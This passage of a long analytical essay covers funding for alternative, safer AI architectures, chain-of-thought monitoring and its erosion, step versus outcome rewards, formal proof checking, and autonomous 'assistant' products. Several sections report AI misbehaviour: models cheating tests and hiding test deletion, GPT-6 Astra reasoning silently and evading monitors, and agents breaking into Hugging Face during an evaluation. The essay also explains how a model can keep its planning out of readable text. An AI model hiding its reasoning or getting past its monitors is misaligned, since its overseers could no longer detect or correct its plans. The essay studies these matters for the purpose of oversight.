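| Four companies' capital spending | 2026 | $720–740 billion | 720–740 billion | Fitzgerald |

The conversions use $1.33 to the pound and 72 US cents to the Canadian dollar, and small changes in either rate wouldn't affect the comparison.

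The three programmes have received or been promised $339 million (10 + 78 + 35 + 216) over about five years, nearly two-thirds of it pledged in September 2026. OpenAI's March round was about 360 times as large. By November investors had become more cautious, and OpenAI had cut the target for its next round from at least $30 billion to between $15 billion and $20 billion. The first $11 billion of that smaller round was still 32 times the three programmes' total.

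### From minutes to training runs

At $725 billion a year, the four companies spend about $1.38 million a minute, or as much as LawZero's first $30 million in about 22 minutes.

The arithmetic is right, but capital spending is the wrong figure to divide by, because it pays for assets that last for years, many of them unrelated to research. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, a Turkish account of the four companies' results, lists buildings, electrical supply, cooling and networks as well as chips. Amazon rents much of this capacity to other businesses, and Meta also uses its own to run social networks. LawZero's $30 million, by contrast, had to cover 18 months of salaries and computing.

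Comparing research budgets with both frontier developers' bills and capital spending also counts some money twice. Amazon and Google sell computing power to Anthropic, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* explains, so part of Anthropic's research bill pays for their data centres.

It is fairer to compare a programme's funding with the cost of one leading system, because that is roughly what its proposers would have to build. At the working range of $300 million to $900 million per system, LawZero's first $30 million would cover 3 to 10 per cent of the cost, ARIA's whole budget 9 to 26 per cent, and the Canadian and German money 24 to 72 per cent. LawZero's initial funding was therefore too small by a factor of 10 to 30, which is a serious shortage but far smaller than the factor of 24,000 in the comparison with capital spending.

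The price of one system is probably too low a funding target, though, because a developer also pays for experiments to learn how to train it. The $5.93 billion Anthropic spent from January to June would have bought between six and 20 leading systems. Unless the estimate per system is much too low, most of that money must have gone on experiments, further training and internal use. Anthropic's spending averaged $32.8 million a day. LawZero's first $30 million would have covered about 22 hours of it, and everything the three programmes have received or been promised would have covered about ten days.

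### What investors paid for

Investors do fund AI companies outside the mainstream path, which weakens the case that lack of money explains most of what happened to the proposals. In *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, Singh cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 independent AI laboratories founded within two years, which together raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35 per cent of them had released a commercial product.

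Yann LeCun's Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs is the clearest test of whether a different architecture deters investors. LeCun left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist in November 2025, arguing that the leading companies' focus on language models would eventually lead to a dead end, and founded the company a month later. In March 2026 it raised $1.03 billion from investors including Bezos Expeditions, Nvidia and Samsung, and it doesn't expect to have anything to sell for about five years.

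The company is building what LeCun calls world models, which are trained systems meant to represent the physical world, remember and plan. Guaranteed safe AI uses the same term but requires world models that people can read and audit, a property the company's models lack.

By 2026, LeCun's company had raised a billion dollars despite an unusual architecture, no revenue and a five-year wait. LeCun says he wants his systems to be controllable, but he promoted the design mainly by pointing to what language models can't do. If he is right about that, his investors will own something valuable whether or not it is any safer. The round is therefore little evidence that they would have paid for safety, and it is hard to say how much a less famous founder with the same idea would have raised.

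Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". The company raised $1 billion within four months. In 2025 investors put in about $2 billion more at a $30 billion valuation, although it had only about 20 employees, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*. The company had also ruled out releasing any product before it reached superintelligence.

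Nvidia then invested in the company in July 2026. Singh, again citing *The Economist*, puts the investment at $5 billion and the company's total funding at $8 billion. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts the total at $7 billion. Even the lower total is about 20 times what the three programmes have received or been promised.

Safe Superintelligence's funding shows that investors will back a company with no customers whose stated purpose is safety, but it doesn't show that they will back a safer architecture, because nobody outside the company knows what its architecture is. Sutskever has told associates that he found a "different mountain to climb" from OpenAI's, which could mean a design that is easier to control or just a better way to make AI capable. Most investors seem to have been drawn by him and by the enormous profits that a superintelligence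 might bring.

Nvidia invested in Safe Superintelligence only after getting rare access to its secret research, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026). Nvidia also had an ordinary business reason to invest. Safe Superintelligence had been using Google's chips and will now use Nvidia's as well, and it expects the deal to increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months, according to Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026). On the same day, LawZero, which could not offer Nvidia shares, announced that Nvidia was donating computing to it.

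Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) commits the company to developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, but the company uses a mainstream architecture. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and complains that the filing plays down how much the company would give up for safety. If he is right, Anthropic thought investors would accept a safety mission more readily than large sacrifices for safety.

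That fits the case of Conjecture, which combined a safety mission with a safer architecture that was expected to be less capable, and raised about $10 million. But one company is weak evidence. Conjecture raised the money in 2022, when investors were putting far less into AI, and its founders were much less well known than Sutskever or LeCun. It also hadn't yet settled on cognitive emulation, so the investors weren't judging that architecture.

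TypeSafe AI, a newer company, raised $870 million for Jev, a model that outputs probabilities instead of text. That is about four times what Canada and Germany committed to LawZero. The company presents Jev as a fast way to automate tasks, according to UA.News' *TypeSafe AI raises $870 mln at $7.5 bln valuation*. Jev's output looks a little like Scientist AI's, but customers want the probabilities so that they can remove people from the process, whereas Bengio wants them so that people or a guardrail can stop it.

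### Public money and its reasons

LawZero chose not to compete for most of this capital. It is a nonprofit, so investors can't buy shares in it. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* quotes LawZero as wanting to be "insulated from market and government pressures". Nonprofit status suits an organisation that wants to be able to withhold a dangerous system, but it limited LawZero to funding from donors and governments. Two governments have now promised several times as much money as its early donors gave.

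The governments, like investors, have their own reasons for funding this work. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026), published seven months before the commitment, named LawZero as a possible joint project in an effort to rely less on foreign technology. When the funding came, LawZero (2026) quoted ministers who praised the design's safety but also talked about sovereignty, Canadian jobs and competitive industries. A government that mainly wants its own AI industry may be less patient with a system that refuses to act, particularly if a mainstream model built at home would do more for the economy.

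ARIA had £18 million ready for its attempt to build a complete system and chose not to award it, so the attempt didn't end for lack of money. A larger award might have attracted a team that could keep up with general models, but ARIA would still have had doubts about an international agreement.

### A demonstration and a competitor

How much a lack of money held the other programmes back depends on what they were trying to pay for. Demonstrating the new part of a design can be very cheap if it uses small simulations and games, as the first tests of human feedback and of Bengio's cautious guardrail did. At a larger scale, ARIA expects a team to verify important software for about £2.5 million to £3.5 million. LawZero's first $30 million was plenty for either kind of work.

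The funding may also have been enough to test a guardrail made from an existing model. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning took less than 2 per cent as much computing power as GPT-3's training. The same share of a system costing $300 million to $900 million would be about $5 million to $15 million. A small organisation could afford a first version, but a good guardrail would probably cost more, because developers now do much more training after the first stage than OpenAI did in 2022. The estimate also excludes salaries and failed attempts.

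Bengio eventually wanted to train LawZero's system "at the same scale as the current frontier AIs", as TRT World quoted him, because a guardrail has to keep up with the agent it monitors. By his account, the cost of the guardrail rises with the cost of the agent.

None of the proposers is known to have published what it would cost to build a replacement for frontier models. LawZero couldn't yet say how much money it was seeking in total, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*, although by September the lab said it needed its new computing infrastructure to do research at scale. Conjecture said only that it couldn't afford to train its "empty language model". ARIA's £18 million was for adapting frontier models that other companies had already trained, not for building a replacement. Without a figure, a willing funder would have had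 trouble telling whether a project needed a little more money for a demonstration or a hundred times as much to compete with frontier models.

Frontier spending is also rising. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent at least $1.20 billion on computing for training, research and internal use, or about $6.6 million a day. LawZero's $30 million launch fund would have covered four and a half days of that. A year later, Anthropic was spending about five times as much. The Canadian and German money is seven times the launch fund, but at the 2026 rate it would cover only about six and a half days, less than one and a half times as many.

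LawZero needs less than Anthropic spends on research, because much of that spending goes to products and to methods that Scientist AI wouldn't use. Better chips also provide more computation per dollar. LawZero can save more by starting from openly available models, whose developers have already paid for the pretraining. But Bengio's team accepts those models only as a stopgap. It would have to train Scientist AI itself from scratch, and the new money might pay for one attempt.

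## Safety-favoured properties that arrived for commercial reasons

No alternative architecture attracted enough money to replace a frontier model. But developers gave their models some of the properties the proposers wanted, such as the tool calls Drexler had predicted, because those properties were useful. Safety researchers also hoped that models would reason in language people can read, that developers would reward sound reasoning as well as right answers, and that computers would check proofs of what AI produced. All three happened, at least in part, while they were profitable. How developers acted when something else was more profitable is better evidence of their reasons.

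### Reasoning in plain language

A language model takes in and produces text, so people might hope to understand it more easily than other kinds of AI. In 2022 the safety researcher Tamera Lanham proposed making use of this by getting a model to think in written English, which overseers would read for signs of deception. Conjecture's readable steps had much the same purpose.

Earlier that year, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google had found a commercial reason for models to write out their reasoning, which was that it made their answers more accurate. When they put a few worked examples before each question, the model wrote out its own steps. On a standard set of school mathematics problems, this raised their largest model's accuracy from about 18 to 57 per cent, with no further training.

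Writing helps because a model can do only a limited amount of calculation before it produces its next token, as Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* Text passes through a stack of layers, each doing one stage of the calculation. A model with 100 layers can do at most 100 stages in sequence before it writes a token. Each token it writes goes back in at the first layer, so over 500 tokens the sequence can be up to 100 × 500 = 50,000 stages long.

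In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that results in mid-2023 had given his team confidence that such training would scale. OpenAI tried it to make its models more capable. According to the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, GPT-4's ability to use written reasoning productively motivated the training.

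ChatGPT showed customers only a summary of o1's chain of thought, according to OpenAI's *o1 system card*. When OpenAI announced o1, its reasons for hiding the full text included a commercial one, competitive advantage, and a safety one, the option of monitoring the chain of thought.

### A fragile opportunity

A second AI system can read a model's chain of thought and flag anything suspicious before the model acts. Models that cheated in tests had often written things like "Let's hack" in it beforehand. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and several safety organisations urged developers to preserve this accidental benefit. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called it a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety.

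Korbak and colleagues gave two reasons why monitoring a model's written reasoning might work. On a hard enough task, a model has to write out its reasoning because the calculation is too long to fit between one token and the next. On easier tasks, it may write only out of habit, which it could lose or learn to override. Monitoring is therefore most useful against harms that need long planning. Even there, a model could write down the harmless part of its reasoning and do the rest silently.

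They also listed ways developers could destroy the opportunity, such as rewarding or punishing the reasoning itself. If a grader reads "I'll just delete the failing test" and lowers the reward, the model may learn not to delete tests, or it may learn to delete them without mentioning it. OpenAI tries to avoid this by hiding the chain of thought from the automated graders that help set rewards, but in some training runs for recent models, graders saw it by accident. OpenAI published evidence that the mistake had not damaged monitorability, and Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

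Another way is to change the architecture so that a model can reason for longer without writing its reasoning down. Korbak and colleagues suggested that developers consider whether to proceed with such a design and document the decision if they release the model, but didn't ask them to rule it out. Pachocki co-wrote the Korbak paper, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

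### The cheaper design

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, uses recurrent depth, also called a looped Transformer, in part of its network. Information from a later layer goes back to an earlier one, so the model uses some layers more than once before it produces a token. If a 100-layer model looped through all its layers twice, it could do 200 stages of calculation before writing anything. A plan that took 150 stages then needn't leave any trace in the text, as it would have without looping.

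Looped models are commercially attractive. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, a model that loops 100 layers twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers while needing less memory. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) reports studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power, at a time when business customers were complaining about their AI bills. Kahn adds that competitors find it harder to copy a model by training on its reasoning if part of that reasoning never appears as text.

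On the day it released Astra, OpenAI stated in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. In OpenAI's tests, Astra also broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, but those results are less reassuring if the model can hide its reasons.

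The change was quick. In March 2026 OpenAI had said it was good news that leading models were surprisingly bad at controlling their chains of thought. In one independent test cited by Understanding AI, Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without writing anything down were 8.6 times those of the next best model. If that model succeeded 20 per cent of the time, Astra would succeed about 68 per cent of the time.

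Pachocki told critics that OpenAI had limited the looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible, and that the longest sequence of calculation per token was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He expected monitoring to become harder anyway, for reasons unrelated to architecture. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published two months later, only partly supports him. It reports that models get better at reasoning without writing as they get better at predicting text, an improvement no developer is likely to give up. But some architectural changes have the same effect, and developers can choose whether to make them. The study also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes. It concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as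 developers scale them up.

Many critics worried less about Astra than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts the effects of advanced AI, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't. Losing readable chains of thought would make incidents harder to investigate. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation in July 2026, investigators relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought to work out what had happened.

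Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, including Korbak and Balesni, who are listed first on the 2025 paper. Balesni said the three had been pressing for industry-wide commitments to preserve readable reasoning, and Korbak believed he was dismissed for raising such concerns. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and that the decisions had nothing to do with speaking out about safety. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

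The decline has continued. GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitors better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, according to the OpenAI system card that Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. This stage uses no monitor that the model could learn to fool. It improved monitorability in all three cases tested, in which models' reasoning had become harder to monitor in different ways. A developer could add this stage to an ordinary model, but a model that had become more efficient by writing less would lose some of that efficiency.

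### Rewarding the steps

A model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Suppose a model is asked how many pens a shop has left if it starts with three boxes of 12 and sells 14. If the model writes that 3 × 12 = 38 and 38 − 14 = 22, its two mistakes cancel out and the answer is correct. Outcome supervision, which rewards the final answer, gives it full marks. Process supervision judges each step and marks both steps wrong.

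Safety researchers had a broader reason to prefer process supervision. In 2022 Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a nonprofit research laboratory, argued that a system trained only on results will use whatever produces good results, including tricks its overseers haven't noticed. If people approve the steps, they don't have to wait for a result or trust a measurement of it. In the same year, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared supervising steps with supervising final answers on school mathematics. Rewarding final answers produced about as many right answers as supervising the steps, with less labelling. But correct reasoning also required feedback on the steps, or a learned grader that imitated such feedback.

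Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI tried harder competition problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They hired people to mark the steps of about 75,000 solutions written by a model, which produced 800,000 labels. They then trained a reward model to estimate pₜ, the probability that step t is correct, and scored a whole solution with n steps as

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

One bad step gives the whole solution a low score. If nine steps score 0.99 and a tenth scores 0.1, the solution scores 0.09. For each test problem, the researchers generated 1,860 solutions and used the reward model to select one. They compared this method with using a reward model trained on final answers, and with taking the most common answer.

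| Method of choosing | Competition mathematics | Other science and mathematics exams |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 69.6% | 61.3% |
| Reward model trained on final answers | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| Reward model trained on steps | 78.2% | 72.9% |

The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, which could have explained the gap. So the researchers ran a smaller experiment that varied only the type of feedback, using the large step-trained model in place of human markers. Step feedback worked better than outcome feedback at every quantity of data. It also worked better than a stricter kind of outcome feedback that was less likely to reward answers that were right by luck.

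Lightman and colleagues concluded that the alignment tax was negative in this case, since the method they expected to be safer also performed better. A developer could therefore have adopted it for its performance alone. But they used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

### Why outcome rewards won

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. During training on mathematics and programming, a simple program checked whether the final answer was right or the code passed its tests. In an early version trained this way without worked examples, the success rate on a hard American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. DeepSeek reported that it had also tried rewarding individual reasoning steps, without success. Steps in general reasoning were hard to define and hard to check, and the model learned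 to exploit a trained grader.

Other researchers describe the same difficulties. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) tried to avoid the cost of labelling steps. Work cited in *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports that graders trained on steps typically fail on mathematics harder than the two standard problem sets. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a learned grader can be wrong in ways a model can exploit. Developers had avoided this problem by checking answers with a program.

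Having people label each step of a solution takes far more work than rewarding outcomes. Lightman and colleagues' 800,000 labels covered solutions to about 12,000 problems, or about 67 human judgements per problem. An outcome reward needs only one correct answer per problem, which a developer can reuse for every new attempt the model makes. By 2026, developers commonly showed a model some long worked solutions and then trained it on checkable outcomes, as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes.

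Meanwhile, some safety researchers had become wary of step rewards. Korbak and colleagues warned that rewarding the reasoning directly could make the text a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions, though they thought some forms of this might also make models reason more safely. If they are right about the risk, developers who used outcome rewards to save money also avoided one thing that could make the chain of thought less faithful. But outcome rewards don't require the reasoning to stay in legible English, and earlier experiments found that models trained with them can drift away from it.

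### A grader that accepts only valid proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro valued checked proofs because nobody has to trust whoever found them, and this also makes a proof checker useful for training. Running it takes little compute, it returns the same result every time, and persuasive writing can't make it accept an invalid proof. Developers can grade numerical answers with an answer key, but most research mathematics asks for a proof. With a checker, they can give a reward of 1 for a valid proof and 0 for anything else, and train on as many theorems as they can state.

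The theorems still have to match what people meant. In the proof language Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, which can't be negative. Someone who overlooks this may write a statement that is much easier to prove than the intended one, and a model will still be rewarded for proving it. Guaranteed safe AI has the same specification problem on a larger scale.

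Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof in July 2024. It trained the system by having it prove or disprove millions of statements in Lean and reinforcing the proofs that Lean's checker accepted. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Another DeepMind system solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

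In DeepSeek-Prover-V2, from April 2025, a general model breaks a theorem into smaller claims and writes each one in Lean with the proof left blank. A smaller model tries to fill in the blanks. DeepSeek uses the completed proofs to start training the final prover, which then learns from whether Lean accepts its proofs. The largest version proved 88.9 per cent of a standard set of school and competition problems, and 49 of 658 problems from the Putnam, a much harder competition for university students.

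General models then caught up without the proof checker. In July 2025 an OpenAI model scored 35 points on the Olympiad problems, enough for gold, within the normal time limit. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language with no mathematical software, and former medallists graded them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks*. Google DeepMind had used formal proof to win silver a year earlier, but that month it matched OpenAI's score with a version of its general model Gemini that also worked in ordinary language.

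Lean returned for a different purpose, checking mathematics produced by AI. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro, as The Free Press Journal reports in *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Referees would need years to read this much new mathematics, so it became worth paying for a mechanical check.

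OpenAI released Lean proofs of about 42 per cent of the main results, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI said that some of the rest might contain problems. The day after publication, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others. Formalisation catches this kind of mistake, because a checker would reject a formal proof with a sign error in it.

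An independent group of mathematicians had advised AI companies to publish formal proofs wherever possible, and had asked them to stop testing advanced mathematics on private models that other scientists can't use. OpenAI consulted the group, but the group didn't endorse the results (Exame, *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada*, 2026).

Developers have also begun to combine formal proof with step rewards. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to label individual steps, then uses those labels to train a grader that reads only ordinary language. This avoids much of the human labelling that made step rewards expensive. But the grader is itself a trained model, so its verdicts don't have the guarantee that Lean's checks provide.

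All of this makes proofs easier to produce, which helps ARIA's verification tools. But checking the theorems in the manuscripts doesn't make the model that wrote them any safer, because no gatekeeper checks what else the model does.

### Does the developer keep it when it costs performance?

A simple inequality describes when a developer will keep a property that has started to cost performance. Let B be the property's value to the business, S the value the developer places on its safety benefit, and L what the developer would gain by dropping it. It keeps the property if

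B + S > L.

Even a developer that cares nothing about safety will keep the property as long as B is greater than L. Suppose readable reasoning is worth $200 million a year to a company because it helps engineers find faults, and a less readable design would save $500 million. If the company keeps the readable design, it must value the safety benefit at more than $300 million. If it switches, it may still value that benefit, but at less than $300 million.

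B has to include every reason other than safety, or the test gives false positives. For example, DeepSeek's early reasoning model mixed languages in its chain of thought, so for R1 the company added a reward for staying in one language. It reported that the reward slightly lowered performance, and said it kept the reward because people prefer readable text. DeepSeek therefore gave up some performance for its readers' convenience rather than for safety. Fear of regulators or bad publicity can also lead a company to accept such a loss.

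OpenAI passes the test on some practices but fails it on readable reasoning itself. Hiding the chain of thought from graders gives up information that could have improved training. OpenAI also monitors all of Astra's tool use for outside customers, which it says takes significant computing power. In April 2026, it published its monitorability tests for others to use and added results to the safety documents of older models, with no obvious commercial benefit. If OpenAI limited looping in Astra for legibility, as Pachocki says, it also gave up some efficiency, though outsiders can't tell how much.

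But OpenAI had already found, in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one's capability and be easier to monitor, though it uses more computing power. It instead released a model with a more efficient design and less monitorable reasoning, followed by one that is even harder to monitor in some tests. It says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. Those evaluations will matter for this test if a poor result stops a release.

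According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki has since proposed that developers agree on common limits, based partly on how well their models predict text, and promise not to cross them until they reach a safety milestone such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. An agreement would reduce L in the inequality, because a company that kept its models readable would lose fewer customers to one that didn't. The proposal suggests that OpenAI sees some value in monitoring but doesn't expect any company to accept the full loss of business alone.

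The test shows what developers did about step rewards, but not clearly why. They used outcome rewards once these were cheaper and worked better, and none is known to have kept step rewards for safety despite these disadvantages. But by then, a developer who cared about safety could reasonably have thought that rewarding the steps would do more harm than good. S may have been negative, which would mean that dropping step rewards was also safer.

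Developers didn't insist on machine-checked proof either. OpenAI and Google DeepMind didn't use it at the 2025 Olympiad, and OpenAI published most of its main results in October 2026 before anyone had formalised them. Formalising them first would have taken time, and a wrong theorem about prime numbers hurts hardly anyone, so even a very cautious company had little safety reason to wait. No frontier developer is known to sell a coding agent that can release only software with a proof. A developer that sold one, and kept that rule while losing customers to faster competitors, would give better evidence that it valued proof for safety.

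## Tool and assistant as names for autonomous products

Frontier developers also kept some of the vocabulary of the safer designs. They call their products assistants, copilots and tools, names that recall Karnofsky's proposal for a program that shows its results and leaves the action to a person. Many of these products now act for long stretches without anyone's approval. Whether the names have become misleading depends partly on what they originally meant.

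### A laboratory for alignment

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt to build a text assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless. The researchers worked at Anthropic, which had no product at the time, and they built the assistant for scientific reasons. People can ask a general assistant for anything, so it can fail in many ways, and researchers can compare different safety techniques on the same system. In their setup, a person typed a request, read two answers and picked the more helpful and honest one.

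The first version of Anthropic's assistant was an ordinary pretrained model given a long prompt. The prompt contained 14 invented conversations between a person and a helpful AI, totaling about 4,600 words, and the model continued in the same manner. So the assistant began as a way for a mainstream model to behave, and Anthropic never presented it as a different architecture.

The assistant described in "A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" (Askell et al., 2021) could only write text. The paper said it should be honest about this, and gave a model that falsely implies it can book a flight as an example of dishonesty. Four years later, OpenAI was advertising an agent that books travel.

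None of the three criteria rules out such an agent. Askell and colleagues considered adding a fourth, "handleable", meaning that the assistant would respond to feedback and carry out instructions as people intended. They compared this to corrigibility, the safety literature's word for an AI's willingness to let people correct it. But a handleable system could still take a thousand actions unsupervised if somebody asked it to. They also warned that they hadn't chosen their criteria with security in mind, and that people might need other protections in case the assistant was not fully aligned.

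### From pair programmer to autopilot

GitHub launched Copilot in June 2021 as an "AI pair programmer" (GitHub, 2021). In pair programming, one person writes code while another checks it at the same screen. Copilot suggested lines or whole functions as the developer typed, and the developer decided which to keep.

In May 2025 GitHub added a "coding agent" to Copilot. When a developer assigns it a task, the agent starts its own virtual machine, changes the code in the background and submits a pull request, which is a proposed change for people to review. By default, GitHub let the agent change only the branches (separate copies of the code) that it had created, restricted its internet access, and barred the developer who had requested a change from approving it.

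A year later, the checking had become partly optional too. GitHub (2026) described its new Copilot app as "agent-native". The version that runs on GitHub's servers asks permission before each write action, but GitHub advises users to "switch to autopilot once you have established trust." Another feature can merge a finished change into the main program once the change meets conditions the user has set. According to The Free Press Journal's *GitHub Launches Copilot Fusion, Claims To Offer Cheaper AI Coding*, by GitHub's count more than 40 per cent of pull requests in September started from an agent's draft, up from 17 per cent in March.

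Microsoft, which owns GitHub, sells a separate Copilot for office work. *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (Spataro, 2026) lists Autopilot among that product's new features. *Copilot Workspaces e Autopilot, l'agente che lavora senza prompt* (TecnoAndroid, 2026) reports that, according to Microsoft, Autopilot can follow up on emails and carry a project forward without waiting for a prompt. Each Autopilot has its own identity in the company's security system and a named person responsible for it. Microsoft now uses the name Copilot for work ranging from finishing a line of code to running a project.

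OpenAI changed its wording more openly. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (OpenAI, July 2025) announced that "ChatGPT now thinks and acts". The agent could browse the web and run code on its own virtual computer, and users could connect it to their email. The announcement also told users that "you're always in control". The agent would ask before making a purchase, require the user to watch while it sent an email, and refuse to make bank transfers. But OpenAI expected to keep adjusting how much oversight it required from users, to make the product more useful.

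*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) calls Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, both "our own coding agent" and "the tool". The second name is probably just ordinary speech, since people call any useful software a tool. The word has also acquired a meaning that nearly reverses Karnofsky's. He imagined a person using an AI as a tool, whereas Anthropic defines an agent as an AI system equipped with tools, such as a way to run code or send messages.

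### How long a model can work alone

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has the best-known measure of how much a model can do unaided. It estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the tasks to a model. The model usually succeeds less often on longer tasks, and METR fits a curve to the results. One way to write it is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

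where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person would need, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The number h is the 50 per cent time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. If h were four hours and β were 1, the model would complete 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 16-hour tasks.

*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gave GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, a time horizon of 3.5 minutes. In May 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at least 270 times as long. METR warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the estimate doesn't establish how far beyond that the model could go.

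The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a person, not how long the model runs. A model may finish in minutes what would take a person all afternoon. A 50 per cent success rate is far too low for most jobs that nobody checks, but a longer horizon means a user could hand over a bigger piece of work and hope to get it back finished.

Users hand over much less than that. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. In early 2026 the median was about 45 seconds, and only about one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 42 minutes. METR had estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, then one of Anthropic's leading models, at nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that the two measurements aren't directly comparable, because METR's tests involve no interruptions and no real consequences.

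Claude Code's longest turns nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. They lengthened gradually, without jumping when Anthropic released a new model. This suggests users were also learning to leave Claude Code alone for longer, or giving it more ambitious work.

### Interface, permissions and capability

A name like "assistant" may describe a product's interface, the permissions people give it, or the capability of the underlying system. In Claude Code, these can change separately. A developer types a request in ordinary language and reads the reply, much as Anthropic's testers did in 2021. Pressing Shift+Tab changes the permissions but not the conversation or the model. A better model raises the capability without necessarily changing the interface or permissions.

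Permissions changed the most during 2026. By default, Claude Code had asked for approval before every command and file change. In March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced a setting in which "Claude makes permission decisions on your behalf". A classifier, a separate automated system, checks each action before it runs and blocks those that seem destructive or irreversible. In August, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers.

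The word "assistant" accurately described Claude Code's interface in both February and September. In February, it also gave a fair idea of the default permissions, since the product waited for its user, but by September the product usually didn't wait. The word did not indicate capability on either date.

Permissions also limit a system only as long as they work. The OpenAI agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, were supposed to be isolated from one another.

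### What approval was worth

Permission prompts often gave users little control in practice. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. Anthropic also found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent.

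A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval. So Anthropic ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through the session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers rejected it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the auto mode classifier. Its totals imply the following breakdown:

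| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

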